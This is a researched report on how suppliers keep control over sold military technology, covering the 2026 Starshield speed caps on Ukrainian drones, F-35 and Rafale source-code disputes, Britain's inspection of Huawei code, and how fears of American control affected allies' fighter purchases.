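On the night of 13 October, Starshield terminals began losing their connections at speeds above about 160 kilometres per hour. Pilots had also recorded interruptions of 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 kilometres per hour, according to NV's *What SpaceX speed curbs mean for Ukrainian middle strikes* (2026). A drone keeps flying when its link drops, but its pilot can no longer steer it reliably.

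The cap most affected medium-range attack drones, which have to reach a high speed at launch and are easier for Russian air defences to shoot down if they fly slowly. Cook reports that Ukraine uses Starshield for strikes up to about 200 kilometres beyond the front, and to steer interceptors into Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Some of Ukraine's most-used drones could fly at only half their earlier speed. However, NV found that troops in fixed positions had no trouble, and that the small quadcopters used near the front do not need satellites. An officer in the Azov brigade reported only a slight loss of tempo.

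Service came back in stages. Within two days terminals worked on the move again, but only up to 160 kilometres per hour, and Ukraine's defence ministry told The Record that the formal limit remained. Ravid (2026) reported in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* that the ministry announced on 24 October that it was recording stable connections above 400 kilometres per hour. The ministry credited direct dialogue and Zelensky's firmness. Zelensky thanked the American media, members of Congress, the State Department and Trump.

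The restoration lasted little more than two weeks. On 12 November Zelensky announced that units had again recorded serious disruption along the whole front line and in Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. A Ukrainian official told Ravid that the restrictions had affected 10 per cent of missions on the first day and 50 per cent on the second, and that every mission failed on the third. Denys Sienik, Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington, said that the system shut down when a drone flew faster than 100 miles per hour (161 kilometres per hour).

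The next day Zelensky said that the restrictions remained and were hampering operations inside Ukraine, according to *Zelenskiy says restrictions still in place on Starshield, hampering operations inside Ukraine* (The Straits Times, 2026). He soon described them as applying to occupied territory. The Ukrainian report *Обмеження Starshield зараз говорить про те, що це зробили SpaceX* (24 Канал, 2026) includes his objection that a limit covering only those areas would be a political decision, because it would partly deny that they belonged to Ukraine. The limit also affected Ukraine's efforts to intercept jet-powered drones there before they reach its cities.

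On 24 November Zelensky told Bloomberg that the limits on Starshield were still in force, according to NV's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense* (2026). He repeated this to the American television channel Newsmax in early December, according to RT's *Зеленский заявил о сохраняющихся ограничениях доступа ВСУ к Starshield* (2026). RT is a Russian state outlet, but its report matches what he had been saying for weeks. RT also reported that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, had said Washington had not yet completed an agreement on Ukraine's access to Starshield. If so, the US government still had to negotiate the terms of access.

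### Who gave the order?

Musk has consistently said that Washington decides. On 15 October he wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield systems, so any limit on their speed or use was up to the military or the president. On 24 October he again said of the US authorities that "what they decide to do is up to them" (DeCamp, 2026, *Musk Says Ukraine Violated Starlink Terms of Service*).

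His admission that SpaceX had throttled commercial Starlink does not explain the loss of Starshield. He said the company had closed a "loophole" that allowed drone attacks. Serhii Beskrestnov, a defence technology adviser to Zelensky, called this very strange. According to *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield* (Cook, 2026), he told reporters that commercial Starlink did not work over Russia and that its speed cap over Ukraine was already as low as 43 miles per hour (about 70 kilometres per hour). On his account, commercial Starlink was of no use for strikes beyond the immediate front line, so closing a loophole in it would not have stopped the missions at issue.

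American officials attributed the decisions to the company. Rubio said that the United States and Trump had "nothing to do" with Starlink's decisions (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*). Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth referred to the "terms of service" (Carter, 2026, *Hegseth points to Starshield 'terms of service' in Ukraine speed cap dispute*). *США не обмежували роботу Starshield в Україні* (ForUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news item that relied on a social media channel, gives a fuller version of his remarks, in which he said that Starlink had the right to make such decisions and that the Pentagon had issued no orders. Neither man explained why a company could restrict a service that, according to its chief executive, the government controls.

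The Reuters report of 15 October is the best evidence of an order. Two US officials and a Western official said the instruction came from inside the White House, and that Pentagon leaders had received a message that Ukraine's Starshield service needed to be slowed. A senior Ukrainian official separately told Reuters that Kyiv had called the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon and learned that the White House had made the decision. These sources were anonymous and did not name the person who made the decision, but they came from more than one government and their accounts agree with Musk's.

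A senior US official replied that "No such request was ever made by the president." That does not rule out a request by someone else, and the White House did not answer when Reuters asked about other members of the administration. Trump himself later denied that the White House was involved, according to Ravid. The Telegraph had reported that Musk urged Trump to restrict the speeds, according to *Musk pushed Trump to slow Starlink in Ukraine, weakening air defenses* (Murdoch, 2026). If that is true, the company and the government may share responsibility.

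The timing of the speed cap fits an attempt to put pressure on Ukraine. Trump blamed Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries for high energy prices before the US midterm elections, and wanted them to stop. On 9 October his envoys told Ukrainian officials in Miami that Washington was frustrated by the continuing strikes, and the cap appeared less than a week later. American officials also threatened to stop warning Ukraine of Russian missile launches, The Straits Times reported, although Trump said on 14 October that Ukraine was still receiving intelligence. The United States therefore had a motive, and some officials were considering other cuts, but this does not prove that the cap was meant to put pressure on Ukraine.

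In November the two sides stopped blaming each other. SpaceX told the news site Axios that Ukraine's report was "false" and that it had made no changes to Ukraine's access. The US government did not comment. According to NV, senior Ukrainian officials told the Financial Times that Washington may have deliberately slowed the service to press Kyiv during talks with Russia. The officials had an interest in that explanation, and "may have" suggests they were inferring a motive from the timing.

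SpaceX's denial is hard to reconcile with what Ukrainian units recorded. The terminals had held stable connections above 400 kilometres per hour in October, so the equipment could work at high speed, although a fault could still interrupt a fast-moving terminal as its link shifts between satellites. The November threshold was also the same as October's, exactly 100 miles per hour, and a random fault would be unlikely to produce that figure twice. The denial could still be literally true if the October limit had remained in the system and somebody other than SpaceX controlled how it applied. That is speculation, and neither SpaceX nor Washington has published the settings that would confirm it.

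### A service reduced by degrees

The speed cap gave whoever imposed it more options than a shutdown. Musk wrote in October that the Ukrainian front line would collapse immediately if Starlink were turned off, and few governments would want to be responsible for that. A cap at 160 kilometres per hour left headquarters, trenches and slower vehicles connected, and mainly stopped fast interceptors and longer-range attacks. The limit could also be raised, lowered or confined to one area without anyone touching the Ukrainians' equipment.

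A partial cut is also easier to deny than the loss of a whole network, which is obvious. If only some drones lose their links, and only at some speeds, the user has to collect flight records, rule out jamming and faulty terminals, and persuade others that the pattern is real. Ukraine did this within days, but it was at war and had thousands of terminals in use. A country that kept its terminals in storage for an emergency might discover a limit only when it needed them.

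Ukraine could not quickly end its reliance on the two SpaceX services. Cook found no real alternative to them, and European members of NATO also depend heavily on American satellites. European governments do have some influence as customers, because they paid for many of the Starlink subscriptions that Ukrainian forces use. The defence analyst Oleh Katkov told NV that SpaceX would give more attention to official questions from Germany or Britain than to appeals from Kyiv. In October, Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, publicly reminded Musk that his European customers were watching.

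Political pressure may have helped to end the October cap, since service returned after Democrats and Republicans protested. The November cap was still in place in early December. According to Silverman, a bipartisan group of nine US senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general in October to investigate whether the department or its contractors contributed to the disruption. Such an investigation could obtain the messages between the White House, the Pentagon and SpaceX, which Ukraine cannot compel any of them to hand over.

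## Would source code give the buyer control?

Source code alone would not give a buyer control of its jet. The buyer could search the code for hidden functions and learn how the aircraft uses its sensors and weapons. To change anything, however, it would also have to turn the code into a working program, get the aircraft to accept that program and test the result. The Pentagon said in 2009 that none of its F-35 partners would get the code, including Britain, which had threatened to leave the programme over access to the code.

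### Britain's dispute over the Joint Strike Fighter

The F-35 began as the Joint Strike Fighter, and Britain was the largest foreign contributor to its development. British ministers expected to be able to adapt it. In December 2000, before Britain had chosen the jet, the defence minister Lewis Moonie told Parliament that its design would accept new weapons throughout its life. According to Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament, he added that the rival manufacturers knew Britain might want to fit the Storm Shadow cruise missile.

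Washington was reluctant to share the code for the jet's electronics. In March 2006 Lord Drayson, Britain's minister for defence procurement, said that Britain would cancel its $21 billion order unless its forces got full access, The Washington Times (2006) reported. Without the code, the newspaper wrote, the jets would remain under American control and could be "switched off" without warning, a rumour that revived in 2025.

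Drayson told Congress on 14 March that Britain needed "operational sovereignty", the ability to use, maintain and modify equipment without the supplier's consent. Australia made a similar demand, according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*. Britain particularly wanted to make urgent upgrades based on operating experience, according to FlightGlobal's *UK offered operational sovereignty*. It did not want to wait for American engineers to fix a weakness in the jet that was discovered during a war.

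President George W. Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, announced a settlement on 26 May. In a joint statement published by the White House (2006), they promised that Britain would be able to "operate, upgrade, employ, and maintain" the jet and so keep operational sovereignty over it, but they left open whether Britain would receive the code. In the same passage, they committed both governments to protecting the jet's sensitive technologies. American officials said the British would be able to adapt the aircraft without American technicians, according to AFP's *Bush Blair resolve dispute over Joint Strike Fighter* (2006).

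The two governments agreed on principles that summer and planned to put the details in classified annexes, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program*, so outsiders cannot check what Washington promised. DefenceTalk's *US Reluctance to Share Technical Knowledge Threatens Joint Strike Fighter Program* reported that in December the House of Commons Defence Committee advised the government not to sign the production agreement unless the Americans gave firm assurances by the end of the year. Otherwise, the committee said, the ministry should put most of its effort and money into an alternative aircraft as a "Plan B". Britain had already spent £560 million on the programme by that March, FlightGlobal noted.

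Drayson signed on 12 December and said he had received "the necessary assurances from the USA", according to FlightGlobal. Air Force Print News' *DOD, U.K. sign next stage JSF agreement* (2006) gives the American account of the signing.

In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the F-35 programme's international affairs, told Reuters that no partner would get the source code. The United States would instead make software changes for its partners at a new facility, probably at Eglin in Florida, according to The Aviationist's *F-35 JSF not an open source platform* (2009). Schreiber said the Americans had found ways for partners to upgrade their jets without the code, but conceded that "Nobody's happy with it completely". A congressional source quoted in *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) said Britain could not easily protest because the Senate was about to consider a treaty relaxing American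 arms-export rules for Britain, and a quarrel over the jet might put the treaty at risk.

Britain answered in December that the 2006 agreements still applied, according to *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes*. Both governments could be right if Britain's operational sovereignty never depended on holding the code. But a country that must ask an American facility to change its software cannot make urgent upgrades on its own, unless the classified annexes give it another way to do so.

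British ministers still say Britain has operational sovereignty. Asked in the House of Lords about a kill switch, the defence minister Lord Coaker cited an earlier answer that Britain could operate its F-35s "at the time and place of the UK Defence's choosing", the UK Defence Journal reported. He also said the ministry understood the aircraft's systems in detail. The quoted answer covers when and where Britain may fly the aircraft, but does not repeat the promise that Britain could upgrade it, which Drayson had most wanted.

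### Four kinds of access

Part of the confusion comes from using "source code" as shorthand for several kinds of access, which give the buyer very different powers.

| Access | What the buyer can do | What the buyer still cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Look for hidden functions and flaws, and learn how the product works | Change the program, or be sure that the product runs the code it read |
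| Changing data files | Describe new radars, targets or routes in a form the program already understands | Make the program do anything new |
| Adding weapons or software | Use its own missiles, jammers or applications through agreed connections | Alter the core program, or stop the supplier from changing the connections |
| Building and signing the whole program | Alter or remove any function and install the result | Make spare parts, or be sure that the hardware is sound |

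Changing data is the most common form of modification. An F-35 customer needs no source code to correct its mission data file because the program stays the same, much as adding a contact to a phone leaves the phone's software unchanged.

Adding a new missile requires more, because the aircraft has to supply it with power, give it a target, tell the pilot when the target is in range and release it safely. Engineers need an interface control document, which describes the messages and electrical connections between the aircraft's computers, sensors and weapons. They may not need the core program's source code, just as a company can make a printer without the source code for Windows. But if the core program can't accommodate the new weapon, someone with its source code has to change it.

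Israel has gone furthest in adding its own equipment to the F-35. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2009) described a plan to add Israeli software to the basic American package. Israel now flies the F-35I, which carries Israeli electronic-warfare and communications equipment and can use Israeli weapons. In 2020 Israel also received an F-35 built for testing, so its engineers can try out changes at home, which the United States usually forbids.

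Neither government has published the full terms, and no public evidence shows that Israel obtained the source code of the American package or the right to replace it. Israel is like a company that may write apps for a phone but cannot rewrite its operating system. It can quickly improve the parts of the jet that its own equipment covers, and its additions would probably keep working if American updates stopped, but it would still need the United States to fix the core software.

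### From the code to the aircraft

A buyer that received the full source code would first have to check that its jets were running it. A compiler translates source code into a binary, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. The buyer can compile the code itself and compare the result with the binary in the aircraft. If the two match exactly, the supplier has almost certainly handed over the right code.

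Exact matches are hard to get because a different version of the compiler, or even a date stamped into the file, can change the binary without changing what it does. The supplier therefore has to hand over its compiler and other tools along with the code, and its build process has to produce the same result each time.

The compiler could also insert a backdoor into the programs it translates. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in a 1984 lecture and showed how to remove every trace of the trick from the compiler's source code. A buyer that used such a compiler from the supplier would get a perfect match and still have the backdoor. The buyer can reduce this risk by repeating the work with an independent compiler, if one exists for the product's processors.

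To run a modified version, the buyer would also need a valid signature. The supplier could agree to sign the buyer's versions, but it could then veto any of them. For real control, the buyer needs a device that accepts its own key, and the supplier's key has to be removed or limited in what it can authorise. Otherwise, the supplier could sign software to replace the buyer's version.

The hardware may also contain functions that no software inspection would reveal. To test its changes before pilots rely on them, the buyer also needs a laboratory that reproduces the aircraft's electronics, and then an instrumented jet for test flights.

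### Britain's inspection of Huawei

Britain had more success getting source code from Huawei, a Chinese company, than from the United States, its closest ally. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine the company's equipment in British telephone and broadband networks. Its record is the fullest public test of whether a country can gain confidence in foreign technology by inspecting it.

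Huawei owned the centre and employed the inspectors. A parliamentary committee objected and recommended that they work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The UK Government reviewed the arrangement and kept them inside Huawei, mainly to give them full access to equipment, code and design teams. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy chair. By 2019 the board's chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with the centre.

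In 2018 the centre's staff of 38 completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British network operators, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). New premises had room for several test networks that copied the operators' own, so inspectors could study the equipment as the operators used it.

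They had much more trouble showing that the code they read was the code in use. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reports that the centre first tried to match the two in 2011 and failed because Huawei had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei appears to have supplied the full code since 2017. Its engineers then found that they could not reliably produce the same binary twice, and a study of four products from different parts of the company found the same fault in all of them. In 2018 the Board concluded that it could give only limited assurance, because nobody could trace the inspected code to the programs that operators were running.

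The centre worked with Huawei to correct the process for the four products. By 2018 it could reproduce one of them, a piece of broadband equipment, but British operators could not install that version because it did not work with other software in their networks. The inspectors found that Huawei's build computers contained leftovers from earlier jobs and some of its compilers could give different results from the same code. Versions of a component that appeared identical also differed significantly.

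The centre had matched eight builds by the end of 2019. This gave confidence that its staff had inspected those products, but the board noted that each match was still a special project, not a routine result of Huawei's work. Huawei promised to supply matching code for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded that Huawei had provided eight qualifying builds during 2020, as expected.

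A match proves only where a program came from, and the board warned in 2019 that it gives no assurance of quality or security. Some of Huawei's code also looked safer than it was. Programmers often copy data within a computer's memory, and a safe copying function checks that the data will fit. Inspectors found instructions that replaced the safe function with one that ignored the size limit but kept the safe function's name, so anyone reading the main code would have seen the safe name. The board suggested that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

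These defects became the main reason for the board's caution. Even a perfect match would have left British networks running poorly written software, and Huawei had produced no credible plan to improve it. The NCSC did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects, but several hundred accidental flaws would give an intruder many ways into the networks without a deliberate backdoor.

American sanctions made the hardware harder to check. When Huawei replaced American components, the board expected the centre to need more staff time and skill to analyse the hardware. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because the sanctions would limit its ability to vouch for them. The British government also ordered Huawei equipment removed from 5G networks by 2027. It stopped publishing the board's annual reports after 2021, according to City A.M.'s *Dorries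 blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*.

Inspection still gave Britain some power. The NCSC knew the equipment well enough to tell Huawei how to repair it in an emergency, as it did once in 2019. That year it also delayed giving Huawei the full details of a serious flaw so that Britain could protect its networks first. But Huawei wrote the repair, and the NCSC did not consider such interventions a sustainable way to run a network.

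Some of Huawei's problems came from its own poor methods. The board said that a well-run software company should routinely be able to match code to product, so a better-organised supplier could make the inspectors' job much easier. A fighter buyer would still have eight million lines to check. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, reading them carefully would take 40,000 hours, or about eight months for a team of 39, the centre's size in 2020, with each person working 1,600 hours a year. This estimate is rough because software tools can speed up the search, but following how the lines interact takes longer than reading them.

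### India's demands over the Rafale

Buying from a European supplier does not necessarily solve the problem, because France has resisted similar demands from India. India wants 114 Rafale fighters, made by the French company Dassault, in a deal worth roughly $39 billion. The two governments had expected to sign the contract early in 2026, but by April the software dispute had helped delay it, according to 19FortyFive's *India Wants 114 Dassault Rafale Fighters* (2026).

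The Wire's *France Will Not Transfer Source Codes for Rafale*, citing a French business outlet, reported that Paris had ruled out handing over the code for SPECTRA, the jet's electronic-warfare system, and for other core electronics. Without the code, India would need French help to fit some sensors and weapons or to customise the software. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told The Wire that this restriction contributed to the loss of at least one Rafale in Operation Sindoor, India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025. His argument is plausible in general, since slow reprogramming can leave a jet poorly prepared for a new threat, but it does not establish what brought down a particular aircraft.

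France may be willing to compromise. In June 2026 French diplomatic sources said Paris was seriously engaging with the request, according to The Wire's *India-France Rafale Deal Unlikely to Be Announced During Modi's Paris Visit*. MiGFlug's *India’s Rafale Deal Hits a Firewall* (2026), an aviation company's blog post, describes a compromise under which Dassault would connect Indian weapons through controlled interfaces and check the results itself. It also quotes an August summary of the French position, which still excluded the radar and SPECTRA code.

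India's most urgent demand may be for the interface control document, as Defence Security Asia's *No ICD, No Deal* argues. That document might let Indian engineers add Astra air-to-air missiles and other Indian-made weapons without repeated French help. The outlet offers little evidence about what the negotiators have asked for, but the distinction between the document and the source code makes a settlement easier to imagine, because France could describe the connections while keeping the code behind them secret.

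Some equipment would be hard to add even then. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reported that Dassault rejected India's plan to put its own Uttam radar in 26 naval Rafales. A radar supplies information to much of the aircraft's software, so replacing it is a more intrusive change than adding a new missile.

Russia is reportedly offering India much wider access to the code and design documents of its Su-57E fighter. Defence24's *India challenges France over Rafale technology* casts doubt on whether Moscow would keep all of these promises. The offer gives India a bargaining point, but the Su-57E's code would not help India modify a Rafale.

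### Why suppliers refuse

Secrecy is the most obvious reason to withhold the code. The F-35's source code shows how the jet combines sensor data and tries to avoid detection, so an opponent could use it to look for weaknesses. According to StrategyPage, all the code would fit on a thumb drive, and the contractors kept it off the internet to protect it from Chinese hackers. Each additional government with a copy would give spies another place to steal it from. A customer's inspectors might also find flaws and keep them for use against other operators.

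Manufacturers also have commercial secrets to protect. According to Hansard's *Joint Strike Fighter*, a British minister told Parliament that the companies that created the aircraft's intellectual property owned it, although the defence ministry could use it for the programme. The companies can charge for upgrades that only they can carry out, and they might have to compete for that work if customers had the code and the right to use it.

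Safety is a better argument against letting buyers change the code than against letting them read it. A mistake in software that controls a fighter can kill its pilot, so engineers test and certify each version before crews fly it. Even a software's original maker can introduce new faults, as Huawei did in 2019 when it repaired a set of serious vulnerabilities and created another major problem. An air force that altered its own jets' software would need to repeat much of the testing, and the manufacturer could reasonably refuse responsibility for the result.

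Compatibility matters because allies expect their jets to exchange data and share updates. If every customer changed the core software, the manufacturer would have to test each update against every national version. The inspectors in Banbury faced a similar problem on a smaller scale in 2019. Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of the same Huawei 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one separately.

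Britain's inspectors read Huawei's code in a secure building. Suppliers that refuse a trusted ally the same access have to cite secrecy, because safety and compatibility don't explain the refusal. Huawei accepted the risk to its secrets because it wanted to sell to British networks, whereas the United States had enough customers for the F-35 to refuse.

### Freedom to modify a shared fighter

Britain is trying to avoid a repeat of its F-35 dispute by designing its next fighter with Italy and Japan. The three countries launched the Global Combat Air Programme in 2022. According to *The New Partnership among Italy, Japan and the UK* (Marrone, 2025), the programme gives them equal rights and rests on the principles of "Freedom of Action and Freedom of Modification". These principles are meant to let each country use and change its own aircraft without asking the other two.

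A country that helps design a jet is more likely to get the source code than an ordinary customer, because its own engineers write part of the software and it can negotiate access before the jet is built. But Britain was also a partner in the F-35 and did not get the code, despite the 2006 promise. Equal rights should put Britain in a stronger position this time, provided the three governments turn that principle into specific arrangements for code, tools, signing keys and test facilities.

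Those arrangements will have to cover Edgewing, the jointly owned company which, as the programme's design authority, is responsible for the whole aircraft's design. In July 2026 it received an 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion to finish assessing the concept and continue detailed design, according to Edgewing's *Next stage of trinational fighter jet programme takes off with £4.6bn contract* (2026). A country that had to send every software change to Edgewing for approval would share in the decision, but it would still need its partners' cooperation when it wanted a change quickly.

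## Have these fears stopped countries buying American weapons?

Fear of American control has delayed some F-35 purchases since March 2025, but it has not caused a widespread move away from the jet. Of seven governments that had ordered or were considering it, Denmark and the United Kingdom announced further purchases and Germany kept its order. Switzerland cut its order because of the cost, Spain ruled the jet out, and Canada and Portugal put off a decision.

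| Government | Decision | Number of F-35s | Reason it gave | Did it cite US control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Under review since March 2025; first two jets received in October 2026 | 88 planned, 16 of them firm | A "changing environment" | Not directly |
| Denmark | Further purchase announced in October 2025 | 16, on top of 27 | Stronger Danish and NATO defences | No |
| Germany | 2022 order kept in 2025 | 35 | Carrying American nuclear bombs for NATO | No; its minister dismissed the fear |
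| Portugal | No decision in 2026 | None ordered | Technical comparison still to come; geopolitics will count | Yes, in March 2025 |
| Spain | Ruled out in August 2025 | None | Preference for European jets | No |
| Switzerland | Order reduced in December 2025 | About 30 instead of 36 | Inflation and higher costs | No |
| United Kingdom | Purchase announced in June 2025 | 12 of the F-35A version | Joining NATO's nuclear mission | No |

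### Officials who named American control

Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, came closest to turning down the jet because he distrusted Washington. He said in March 2025 that the American position on NATO made Portugal rethink its options, because "the predictability of our allies is a factor to be reckoned with", Fortune (2025) reported. In the same interview he raised the possibility that the US would limit the jet's use, maintenance and parts. He could fear this kind of supplier leverage without believing the jet had a kill switch.

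Portugal had not ordered any F-35s, so Melo was not cancelling an order. In July 2026 he said the process of replacing the country's old F-16s had still not opened and that a technical team would compare the candidates (Marcela 2026, *Ministro da Defesa promete substituição dos caças F-16 para "breve"*). By October he was saying the choice would not come that year and would take account of Portugal's relationship with Washington (ECO 2026, *Nuno Melo quer serviço militar voluntário em 2027*). That could now favour the F-35, since a government worried about losing American protection may not want to offend the Americans by buying elsewhere.

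Valduga's *Ex-ministro da Defesa de Portugal diz que comprar o F-35 seria um erro* (2026) reports that João Gomes Cravinho, a former Portuguese defence minister, said on 26 September that buying the F-35 would be a grave error. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the F-35 the best fighter in the world during a visit in October. Jornal Económico's *Caças suecos aceleram na corrida para substituir F-16* (2026) lists the Swedish Gripen, the Eurofighter Typhoon and the French Rafale as European rivals.

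Denmark had a more specific reason for concern, because Trump wanted to take over Greenland, a Danish territory. In March 2025 Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted his part in choosing the F-35. He could imagine the United States demanding Greenland and threatening to disable Denmark's weapons if Denmark refused. Seven months later the Danish government announced that it would buy 16 more F-35s. Jarlov belonged to an opposition party and did not speak for the government, but the ministers who placed the new order knew of his public warning.

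Canada's motives are less clear. Its new prime minister, Mark Carney, ordered a review of the F-35 purchase in March 2025, after Trump had started a trade war with Canada and threatened to use economic coercion to make it the 51st American state. A defence spokesman said only that the government would look for other options "given the changing environment", as Dazio and Copp reported. That phrase could cover tariffs, the threat of annexation and fears about American control over the jets.

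As of October 2026, Canada had committed to buying only 16 F-35s, and its review of the full purchase had no deadline (Buckby, *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets*, 2026). The air force accepted its first two jets that month at Luke Air Force Base in Arizona (BNN Bloomberg, *Canada receives its first F-35 jets from U.S.*, 2026). A few days later, the defence minister, David McGuinty, said the full purchase was still under review (paNOW, *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets*, 2026).

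Canada may buy from both suppliers. Industry sources said in June that the government was considering a mixed fleet of F-35s and Gripens, possibly larger than the 88 jets originally planned (Charron 2026, *Ottawa eying larger fighter jet fleet of F-35s and Gripens*). A second type would give Canada something to fly if F-35 support stopped, but it would be expensive because it would need its own spare parts, simulators and trained mechanics.

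### Price, tariffs, jobs and delivery dates

Switzerland reduced its F-35 order mainly because of cost, and American control had little to do with it. The government had agreed to buy 36 jets for about 6.035 billion francs and told voters that the price was fixed. Larson (2026) reports in *Switzerland Is Cutting Back on Its Lockheed Martin F-35A Joint Strike Fighter Order* that a parliamentary committee found no fixed price had ever existed. Keeping all 36 jets would cost another 1.1 billion francs, so the government decided to ask for 394 million more and accept about 30.

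The Swiss government announced the reduction in December 2025 and blamed inflation (Corriere del Ticino, *F-35, la spesa non deve decollare*, 2025). The defence minister, Martin Pfister, later called the lack of a fixed price a problem (Heimann, *F-35-Fixpreis war für Verteidigungsminister Pfister ein Fehler*, 2026). In September 2026 the lower house of parliament refused to halt the purchase (Swissinfo, 2026).

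Swiss critics raised the question of control as early as 2021. One opponent said that a country buying the F-35 would always have the CIA in the cockpit, according to 19FortyFive's *Buying the F-35 Means You ‘Have the CIA With You in the Cockpit’*. In August 2025, Trump imposed a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods, and some politicians wanted to cancel the jets in response. The government kept to its decision to buy them despite both objections.

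Cost also complicates the Canadian review. In June 2025 Canada's auditor general reported that the estimated cost of the 88 jets had risen from C$19 billion to C$27.7 billion. Saab, which makes the Gripen, has offered Canada work overhauling the plane's engines in Mississauga, near Toronto. A government could prefer that offer even if it trusted Washington completely. But Canada probably would not have reopened a signed agreement without Trump's threats.

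Spain had an industrial motive too. When it ruled out the F-35 in August 2025, it said it would buy the Eurofighter or the Future Combat Air System, a fighter that France, Germany and Spain were developing. Spanish factories build parts of the Eurofighter, and the government had already promised to spend most of its extra defence money at home. Spain was also quarrelling with Trump, who had criticised it in June for refusing to spend 5 per cent of its national income on defence. Because the decision fits a policy of buying European, it is weak evidence that Spain feared a cut-off.

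Slow delivery has probably done more than fear of kill switches to push buyers of air-defence missiles towards Europe. Switzerland began looking for a European system as a fallback because its American Patriots were late (Ruitenberg, 2026, *Patriot production delays prompt Switzerland to seek European air-defense fallback*). Washington had put Ukraine's needs ahead of Switzerland's. Denmark chose the Franco-Italian SAMP/T over the Patriot in September 2025, citing price and delivery time. A month later it announced the extra F-35s, for which Europe had no close substitute.

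Concerns about delay and control overlap, because the American government decides which buyers get missiles first. But a buyer that turns to Europe for faster delivery might return if American factories caught up, while faster production alone wouldn't reassure a buyer that fears coercion.

### Turkey's removal from the programme

Turkey is the clearest case of the United States withholding F-35s from a partner. It joined the programme in 2002, made parts for the jet and planned to buy 100. In July 2019 it took delivery of the S-400, a Russian air-defence system, and within days the White House announced that Turkey could no longer take part. The *Statement by the Press Secretary on Turkey's Decision* (2019, American Presidency Project) said the F-35 could not coexist with "a Russian intelligence collection platform". Washington feared that the S-400's radar would track Turkish F-35s in routine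 flight and that Russia would learn how to detect them.

Turkey called its removal from the F-35 program unilateral and unfair. It denied that the S-400 endangered the jet and complained that Washington had never answered its proposal for a working group that would include NATO (Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Release Regarding the U.S.’s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019)). The worry about the S-400 was technically plausible, but the proposed group might have tested it.

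Turkey and the United States both lost money. Turkey says it paid the programme $1.4 billion, and in September 2024 President Recep Tayyip Erdogan was still claiming $1.45 billion, according to Al-Monitor (2024). Turkish companies made more than 900 of the jet's parts, and the Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million on moving that work elsewhere, mainly to American factories, The Express Tribune reported.

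Turkey had formally accepted six F-35s, but they never left the United States. Janes reported that the US Air Force later absorbed them, while Middle East Eye reported that they were still in storage. The Pentagon also bought eight jets because Turkey was removed from the F-35 program, according to The National. Turkey's formal exclusion did not take effect until 23 September 2021, according to Evrensel's *Turkey was officially removed from the F-35 program on September 23rd*.

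Turkey negotiated for American F-16s and ordered 20 Eurofighters from Britain for £5.4 billion, plus £2.6 billion for support, according to MiGFlug's *Kicked Out for Russia, Turkey Just Bought British Jets*. It also kept trying to get the F-35.

In July 2026 Trump said in Ankara that he would lift the US sanctions on Turkey over the S-400, though legal obstacles to Turkey's return to the F-35 programme remained. Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu urged him not to sell Turkey the jet, saying it would upset the military balance in the Middle East (Cook, Fraser and colleagues (2026), in *‘Sometimes you get along with the toughest people’*).

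On 1 December Trump announced that Turkey had agreed to give up the S-400 and that "we're going to get Türkiye the F-35s". Two days later Turkish defence officials said only that the talks would continue, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Defense officials* (2026). A 2019 American law forbids the sale while Turkey has the S-400, so Trump's promise depends on where the missiles go. Reports named the United Arab Emirates as the destination, but neither government had confirmed one, according to Satam's *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s* (2026). Greece's defence minister said his Saudi counterpart had denied any plan to take them.

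If Turkey does hand over the missiles, Washington will have used the F-35 to reverse another country's arms purchase, although this will have taken seven years. Other buyers can take some comfort that the United States stated its condition in advance and Turkey chose to break it. But a founding partner with money and factories in the programme still lost its jets, and years later it had not received its refund.

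### The F-47 remark

On 21 March 2025, three days after the Pentagon denied that there was a kill switch, Trump gave allies a new reason to worry. While announcing the F-47, a future American fighter that Boeing will build, he said that the United States might sell "toned-down versions" to certain allies. "We like to tone them down about 10 percent," he said, because "someday, maybe, they're not our allies" (Trump (2025), in *Remarks on Next Generation Air Dominance and Military Readiness*).

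Trump was describing a weakened export version of the jet, and selling such versions is an old practice. Congress had gone further with an earlier stealth fighter, the F-22, and banned its export. A buyer that knows the limits can decide whether the jet is still worth the price, but Trump did not say what the missing 10 per cent would be or whether buyers would know.

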